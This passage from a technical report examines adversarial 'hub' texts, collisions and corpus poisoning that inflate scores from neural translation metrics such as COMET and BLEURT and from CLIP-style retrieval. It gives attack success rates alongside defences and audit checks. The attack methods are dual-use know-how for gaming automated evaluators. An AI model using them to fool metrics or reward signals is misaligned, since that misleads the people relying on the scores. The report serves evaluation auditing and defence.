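|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection, Microsoft data | Judged a paraphrase | 97.8 | 98.6 |
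| Paraphrase detection, Quora questions | Judged a paraphrase | 97.3 | 88.8 |
| Article search | An article ranked 900–1,000 enters the top 10 | 49.9 | 12.3 |
| Choosing a chat reply | Ranked first | 99.8 | 86.0 |
| Summarising news | Picked as the top sentence | 99.4 | 30.4 |

Requiring collisions to be fluent makes them slightly less effective in some tasks and much less effective in others. Collisions are not always as unrelated to the input as their name suggests. For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, one began "Pay off your mortgage" but also contained "marijuana" and "Seller". Song and colleagues had excluded the input's content words and the words the model scored as most similar to the input, but this evidently left some related ones.

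Fluent collisions are harder to filter out than unrestricted ones. A common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On the chat data, a threshold that caught 90% of the unrestricted collisions also rejected 5.2% of real text, while one that caught 90% of the fluent collisions rejected 93.8% of real text.

Each collision targets one input, and whether it works also depends on the model. Of the unrestricted collisions for a paraphrase detector built on the language model BERT, 64.5% fooled a second BERT detector trained from a different random start, but none fooled a detector built on RoBERTa, another pretrained model.

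The baseline was a simpler gradient method that starts from a repeated word such as "the", uses one gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement, and tests only the most promising ones. It placed 78.5% of its texts first in the chat task, compared with 99.8% for the full method. An auditor could still use the same estimate to shorten local search, which tested all 250,000 tokens at every position for COMET.

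### Aiming at the centre of many queries

An attacker who wants one document to appear in many searches can target the mean of the normalised query embeddings. CLIP's hub embedding is likewise the mean of the normalised image embeddings. Inverting the query mean with vec2text would produce a document that the attacker could add to the collection. Adding such documents is usually called *corpus poisoning*. Once the inverter and corrector are trained, each new group of queries requires only one more inversion.

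The step most likely to fail is turning the centre of the query embeddings back into text. Vec2text's inverter produced a garbled blend from the average of two unrelated sentences' embeddings, and the centre of thousands of varied queries may be even further from any sentence's embedding. Queries on one topic have more similar embeddings, so their centre should be easier to invert, but the resulting document would be retrieved only for searches on that topic.

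This problem doesn't arise with images and sounds, because gradient ascent can adjust them directly. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* starts from an arbitrary image and takes 1,000 steps to move its embedding towards the centre of the embeddings of 100 random text queries. It changes each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the image still looks much the same.

With the encoder ImageBind, the altered image ranked first for about 85% of 25,000 test queries. In one comparison, it ranked first 21,136 times, compared with 102 times for the most frequent unaltered image. The correct image ranked first for 10.9% of queries, down from 48.4%. Across four encoders, the altered image ranked first for 62% to 98% of queries. Sound was somewhat harder to attack, with an altered clip ranking first for 52% or 58% of captions, depending on the encoder.

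The result depends heavily on the target. An image aimed at the most central real query instead of the average came first for only 11.8% of queries. This matters for text attacks, because an inverter that falls back on an ordinary query would lose most of the benefit of aiming at the centre.

The attack was weaker when the queries were also images. With ImageBind, the hub ranked first for 5.5% of image queries, although it reached the top ten for 87.7%. Real images are closer to one another than to texts, so a hub has to be closer to an image query than to a text query to rank first.

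When the attacker had no white-box access to the target encoder, images made with three substitute encoders came first for about 76% of queries if one of the substitutes closely resembled the target, and for at most 0.2% otherwise. A search that used only the target encoder's outputs, calling it up to 100,000 times per image, produced images that came first for between 0.7% and 5% of queries.

### Methods that reduce hubness

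*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* also tested a defence called Querybank Normalisation. The search system keeps a bank of typical queries and notes which items come up often for them. If one of those items ranks first for a new query, the system replaces each similarity s with

exp(βs) / Σₖ exp(βpₖ)

where pₖ is the item's similarity to the k-th of its closest queries in the bank, and β controls the strength of the correction. Take β = 20 and three bank queries. A hub with a similarity of 0.4 to the new query and to all three bank queries gets 1/3. An ordinary item with a similarity of 0.35 to the new query, and 0.35, 0.1 and 0.1 to the bank queries, gets 0.99 and overtakes the hub.

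The defence works much better against a hub for all queries than against one for a chosen subject. These are the percentages of targeted queries for which the hub came first:

| Queries targeted | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| Queries containing a certain word | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| A cluster of similar queries | 100.0 | 95.3 |

A hub for one subject doesn't stand out for most queries in the bank, so the correction barely affects it. The full defence is also demanding to run because the system must update its records whenever someone adds an item. With a less demanding version, the hub for all queries came first for only 3.3% of queries but still reached the top ten for 45.2%.

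### When inversion is worth the effort

The methods differ in the access they need and in what they produce:

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Readable result | One result for many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, then local search | Embeddings; for COMET, also gradients of the scoring network | An inverter, then hours on eight GPUs | Only before local search | Yes |
| Training a translator | Scores | Fine-tuning a translator | Often | Yes for BLEURT and BARTScore |
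| Genetic algorithm | Scores | Up to 600,000 scores per sentence | Partly | No |
| Gradients over tokens | Weights and gradients | A new search for each input | If the objective includes fluency | No |
| Altering an image or sound | Weights and gradients | 1,000 steps | Close to the original | Yes |

Inversion adds a way to find a readable text whose embedding is close to a chosen vector. This is most useful when a formula gives the best vector, as with CLIP, or when an auditor wants texts for many vectors and can reuse one inverter.

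Readability alone is a weaker reason to train an inverter, because other methods can also produce readable text. Fine-tuning on BLEURT produced a mostly readable sentence that scores well against any reference, and Song and colleagues got fluent text by adding a language model to the search.

MetricX processes the source and the translation together, so the translation has no embedding of its own to invert. The paraphrase detectors that Song and colleagues attacked also process their two input texts together. For a metric like this, an auditor who has only scores can run the genetic algorithm with the average score over a tuning set. If the metric is meant to serve as a training reward, fine-tuning a small translation model on it is a more realistic test, because it finds the texts that such training would produce.

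## Checking whether a metric's score can be trusted

Searching for an overrated text can take hours or days of computing. An auditor who only has to judge a reported score can start with faster checks that need only the metric and a test set.

### Scoring text that ignores the input

The simplest check is to score one constant text against every test case. Any sentence gives a rough figure, but a known hub text is a much stricter test. For English–Japanese on WMT'24, Deguchi and colleagues give these COMET scores:

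| Output | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub text | 79.1 | 6.9 | 42.5 | 91.7 |
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 99.7 |

The hub text contains no information about any source sentence, so a system can average 79.1 without using its input. M2M100's mean is 71.4, which is 7.7 points lower. With 997 test cases, the standard errors of the two means are 6.9/√997 ≈ 0.22 and 15.4/√997 ≈ 0.49. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.54, so chance cannot explain the gap. A mean of 71.4 is therefore not enough, by itself, to provide evidence that a system translates at all.

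An unusually small spread in scores is also a warning sign, although a uniformly good translator would have one too. A constant text's score varies only because the test cases differ, and here its variance is a fifth of M2M100's (48 against 237).

If both sets of scores were normally distributed and independent, the hub text would outscore M2M100's translation on about 68% of test cases. The true share is probably lower, because a few very bad translations pull down M2M100's mean. Its worst score is 3.7 standard deviations below that mean, while its best is only 1.8 above. An auditor who has the individual scores should count the cases where the hub text scores higher.

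Another way to remove the input's influence is to score real outputs against the wrong test cases. The auditor has to keep each source paired with its reference when shuffling, because if only the references move, each output still matches its source. The drop in the average score is the part that depends on the input. If a system always writes the same text, shuffling only changes the order in which the scores are added, so the drop is exactly 0 and exposes the system, however fluent the text is. The test is less sensitive to a system that uses a hub text only for hard sentences.

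Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, ran a similar check on WMT'23. They replaced the translations with human-written sentences from the previous year's references. These are the scores of the 2022 version of COMET, on a scale to 100:

| Text scored | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations by an online service | 83.7 | 86.2 | 85.5 | 80.3 |
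| Unrelated human sentences | 37.3 | 43.4 | 33.4 | 35.0 |
| The same sentences with shuffled words | 24.4 | 41.9 | 26.4 | 34.7 |
| Empty lines | 33.5 | 39.2 | 35.3 | 37.4 |

The version of COMET that has a hub text still seems to pass a test on ordinary sentences, because it scores real translations 43 to 52 points higher than unrelated sentences. Such a test shows how a metric scores ordinary mistakes, but it misses the rare texts that the metric overrates most.

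The German hub text scored 68.4 on the same English–German test set, but Deguchi and colleagues had tuned it on that set. Their Japanese hub text, which they had not tuned for German or English output, scored 62.1 for English–German and 60.7 for German–English. Both scores are below M2M100's (66.0 and 75.6) but about 25 points above those of unrelated human sentences. An auditor can therefore reuse a published hub text as a first test in other languages.

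All these comparisons require scores computed with the same software. Zouhar and colleagues found that an outdated version of Python installs an old COMET package, which scored the online service's English–Chinese translations at 91.1 instead of 86.2. Running COMET with 8-bit numbers to save memory raised the average English–German score from 82.2 to 85.2 and reduced the share of system pairs it ranked in the same order as people did from 88.5% to 38.5%. At least 12% of the papers they examined did not report the COMET model used.

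### Adding a metric that shares no encoder

A metric that uses no embeddings, such as chrF, cannot have a hub embedding. For Japanese, chrF gives the hub text 2.7 and M2M100's translations 21.4, whereas COMET scores the hub text higher. When two metrics disagree this much, someone should read the outputs.

A low chrF score can also come from a good translation in different words, or from a bad reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that in the WMT campaigns it examined from 2022 to 2024, professional translators had marked errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair. In the 2024 English–German data, chrF's correlation with human ratings was 0.14 for segments whose reference had no marked errors and −0.16 for the rest. The segments with marked errors in the reference were probably harder to judge in general, since a metric that doesn't use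 references also did worse on them. Still, chrF is better suited to catching gross failures than to ranking good systems.

chrF also needs a reference, and WMT (2026) planned to provide none for many language pairs. WMT's page for the metrics task describes the remaining references as machine translations that people have edited or a program has selected. These references may keep much of the original system's wording, in which case chrF would favour systems that produce similar wording.

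chrF can't compare a caption with an image, so an auditor of CLIPScore might add a second CLIP-type model. Deguchi and colleagues searched for a separate hub text for each encoder, so a hub text found for one model may score badly on another. The auditor has to measure whether it does.

A second neural metric is a weaker check than it seems, because it may overrate the same texts as the first. Suppose each metric overrates 10% of bad texts. If their mistakes are independent, both overrate only 1% of bad texts, but if they share a weakness, that figure can be as high as 10%. Metrics often use the same pretrained encoders and are trained on the same human ratings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that the scores of trained metrics often correlate highly with one another.

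Kim, Park and Kim tested whether disagreement between XCOMET and a reference-free metric built on the same pretrained model reveals a corrupted reference. The size of the disagreement was a good signal when the reference was an unrelated sentence or contained untranslated fragments, but it was no better than guessing when the reference contained a wrong name.

A language model that judges translations gives a more distinct second opinion. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large language models did well at ranking translation systems, while reference-based metrics were better on single segments. Language model judges also have weaknesses, as the Ehime team showed with its note about a professional translator.

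### Filtering suspicious outputs

Language identification can catch output in the wrong language, which COMET is known to penalize too little. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced Russian translations with Ukrainian translations of the same sentences, the COMET score fell only from 85.3 to 79.7. Chinese translations scored 53.6, higher than unrelated sentences in correct Russian (46.3). The researchers recommend setting the score of any empty or wrong-language output to 0 before averaging.

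Deleting empty outputs instead of scoring them zero would reward a system for producing them. Suppose 10% of a system's German outputs are empty and the rest average 83.7. The system's overall average is about 78.7 if the empty outputs keep their COMET scores, 75.3 if they are scored zero, and 83.7 if they are deleted.

Language identification may miss a hub text. The Japanese hub text mixes Latin, Chinese, Burmese and Thai characters with a long stretch of Japanese, so a program that assigns one language to the whole text could label it Japanese. Checking for scripts that rarely appear in the expected language, such as Burmese in Japanese text, is safer. Latin letters are a weaker sign because Japanese text often contains them in product names.

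A search for duplicates catches any system that outputs a hub text for every source, whether or not the text is readable. The program should look for identical outputs with different sources, but allow for short replies such as "Thanks!", which can be correct for many sources. It should also look for near-duplicates, like the two versions of the hotel review from the translator trained on BLEURT.

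Another filter rejects texts whose perplexity under a language model is above a chosen threshold. For n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

The perplexity is 5 if every token has a probability of 0.2, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 0.0001, as might happen in text that jumbles several scripts.

Technical terms cause false alarms, especially in short texts. A text of ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5. Replacing one token with a rare term of probability 0.00001 raises the perplexity to about 13.5. In a heading of three tokens, the same replacement raises it to about 136. A threshold that suits full sentences could therefore reject correct translations of chemical names, part numbers and headings.

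If the filter sets scores to 0, wrongly rejecting 1% of translations that average 84 lowers a system's score by 0.84 points, nearly the one-point gain that Pombal and colleagues treat as a clear improvement. High perplexity should therefore prompt a closer look instead of an automatic zero. Comparing the output's perplexity with the reference's would also help, because a correct reference for a technical sentence contains the same rare terms.

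Fluent hub texts pass both the language filter and the perplexity filter. Deguchi and colleagues note that the readable sentence from their inverter is much harder to detect automatically than the final hub text. But COMET also overrates it less, giving it 46.9 on the WMT'23 English–German test set, only about ten points more than unrelated human sentences. The danger is greater with a metric like BLEURT, which gave the readable hotel review a high score. Perplexity was also nearly useless for detecting Song and colleagues' fluent collisions.

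### Reducing hubness in the embedding space

Filters leave the metric unchanged, while hubness reduction changes how the system compares embeddings so that no item is close to everything. Nielsen and Hansen got their best results by combining two methods.

The first step, which they call f-norm, is a normalisation. For each entry of the embeddings, it draws as many random numbers from a standard normal distribution as there are texts, and assigns them in the order of the original values. If three texts have the values 5, 0.1 and 7 in some entry and the random numbers are −0.8, 0.3 and 1.1, the new values are 0.3, −0.8 and 1.1. After doing this for every entry, it divides each text's new vector z by its length:

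x′ = z / ‖z‖

The resulting vectors spread out almost evenly around the origin, so hardly any text is more central than the others.

The next step, mutual proximity, asks whether two texts are close from both sides. With d for their distance, and Dₓ and D_y for the distances from x and y to a randomly chosen other text, a simple version that treats the two as independent is

MP(x, y) = P(Dₓ > d) · P(D_y > d)

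Suppose a hub is at a distance of 0.50 from x, and an ordinary text is at 0.55. 95% of texts are further from x than the hub is, and 90% are further from x than the ordinary text is. The hub is close to everything, so only 40% of texts are further from it than x is, compared with 90% for the ordinary text. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 for the hub and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 for the ordinary text, so the ordinary text now counts as the nearer neighbour.

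Nielsen and Hansen tested the combination by classifying newsgroup messages according to their nearest neighbours. With one widely used Sentence-BERT encoder, the skewness of the neighbour counts fell by 75%, from 7.58 to 1.89, and the error rate fell by a relative 9%, from 31.8% to 28.9%. On two other collections, where hubness was already low, the error rate barely changed.

With mutual proximity alone, the ten empty messages that were hubs for one of Nielsen and Hansen's own encoders still appeared on more than 100 neighbour lists each. With the combined method, every empty message appeared on between 4 and 17 lists.

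All these hubs occurred naturally, so the experiment does not show whether the method would stop a hub text built on purpose. The closest evidence comes from the defence against adversarial images, which blocked a hub aimed at all queries but did not block a hub aimed at a single subject.

Applying the method to a metric is also difficult. COMET's scoring network was trained on the original embeddings, so it would need retraining. With f-norm, a text's embedding also depends on the other texts in the collection, so scores from different studies would not be comparable.

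For CLIPScore, an auditor could try a simpler correction that subtracts a caption's average cosine with a fixed bank of n images:

s(c, v) = cos(c, v) − (1/n) Σⱼ cos(c, vⱼ)

Any constant caption then averages exactly 0 over the bank, so no single text can score well on all of it. A text aimed at one subject could still score well on that subject. The correction might also weaken the metric's agreement with human ratings, which the auditor would have to measure.

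### How newer metrics handle bad text

Developers have started to train metrics on the kinds of text that fooled earlier ones. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, added a small share of artificial bad translations to the training data, such as fluent but unrelated sentences and translations with missing or added content. MetricX-25 also receives the names of the source and target languages, mainly to help it recognise when untranslated text is acceptable, but this information would also help it spot output in the wrong language. The published results measure agreement with human ratings of ordinary systems, so they provide little evidence of how well the metric would resist a deliberate search for texts it overrates.

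The November 2026 study by Kim, Park and Kim tested eight metrics, five of which use references. They kept each translation fixed and corrupted its reference in seven ways, using 705 segments for each of three language pairs. A metric fails on a segment if the corrupted reference gives a higher score than the clean one. These are the failure rates in per cent for three of the corruptions:

| New reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
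|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring sentence | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| A translation into another language | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| The same text with other names | 98 | 95 | 65 | 27 | 23 |

One version of the shuffled-reference check uses a neighbouring sentence and leaves the source unchanged. XCOMET passed this check comfortably: its score dropped by an average of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

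A reference in another language lowered the XCOMET score by only 0.18. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the reference still has the right meaning. But when Kim, Park and Kim ranked nine translation systems with such references, XCOMET and MetricX-24 each reversed the order of three or four of the 36 pairs of systems. The metrics' multilingual encoders probably explain the small drop in score, and may also cause the metrics to score output in the wrong language too highly.

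The results for names are harder to trust. Replacing names in a reference should remove matching characters and lower chrF slightly, but chrF rose by 43 points on average. The language model that replaced the names may also have rewritten much of the surrounding text. Unless the rise in chrF can be explained, these results are weak evidence about how metrics treat names.

In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) show XCOMET failing on ordinary, fluent translations. They collected 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts, which people had rated from 0 to 3. For 29.4% of them, XCOMET gave a score above 0.7 although the human rating was 0 or 1. The collection has equal numbers at each rating, so XCOMET scored about 59% of the poor translations above 0.7. Its average score rose from 0.57 for error-free translations to 0.74 for those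 with severe errors.

Qiu and colleagues blame literal translation. In one post, the writer asks what something cost, using the Chinese word for "metre" as slang for money. A translation with the question as how many metres the person bought scored 0.88. The collection focuses on slang and wordplay, so the rate would probably be lower on other kinds of text.

The easier checks would miss such errors because the output is fluent English, differs from post to post and closely follows its source. Finding the errors requires a reader who knows the slang. When given short notes explaining the slang, a small language model exactly matched 44.4% of the ratings, up from 31.6% without the notes. Random guessing would match 25%.

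### Who decides what people evaluate at WMT

A misleading metric does more harm when it is used to choose which systems people evaluate. Deguchi and colleagues say that WMT used COMET in 2024 to choose which systems got a human evaluation. But Kocmi and colleagues describe their 2025 procedure as a slight update to the previous year's metrics and how they were combined, which suggests that WMT used more than one metric in 2024.

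In 2025, the organisers could not afford to have people judge every submission. For most language pairs, they averaged five scores: two from language models acting as judges and three from the trained metrics MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. They first rescaled each metric's scores x:

z = (x − median) / (highest − 25th percentile)

The median is never below the 25th percentile, so z can't exceed 1, and one metric can add at most 0.2 to the average of five. But z has no lower limit. A hub text with a z of 1 on XCOMET and −2 on the other four would average −1.4. It would therefore be hard for a text to win a place through an inflated score on only one metric.

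Fooling the three trained metrics together would be more effective. For English to Egyptian Arabic, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score from one of the two language-model judges and the second highest from the other, but came eighth overall because the trained metrics preferred other systems. It still got a human evaluation because the organisers took the eight best systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, then added the best of the rest until they had 18.

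The organisers did not trust the neural metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so they based the automatic ranking for these languages only on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. Half of the 32 language pairs had no human evaluation, so the automatic ranking was final.

Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that the 2026 task would drop this preselection by automatic metrics and have people evaluate all systems. The organisers reserved the right to exclude obviously broken systems, and planned to show annotators fewer and fewer outputs from weaker systems.

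*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to choose which systems people rate, though WMT may have used another. People first rate every system once. The procedure then chooses the next system to rate with a probability proportional to 1/rank. With four systems, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, and the ranks change as new ratings arrive. A system that always outputs a hub text would quickly fall to the bottom because its rank depends on human ratings.

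*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counts 102,060 annotated items and 48 systems in the evaluation's released data. Under the evaluation's rules, a single metric could affect the main WMT ranking only if the organisers used it to identify broken systems. Outside such campaigns, a developer who relies on COMET alone is still basing decisions on one metric.
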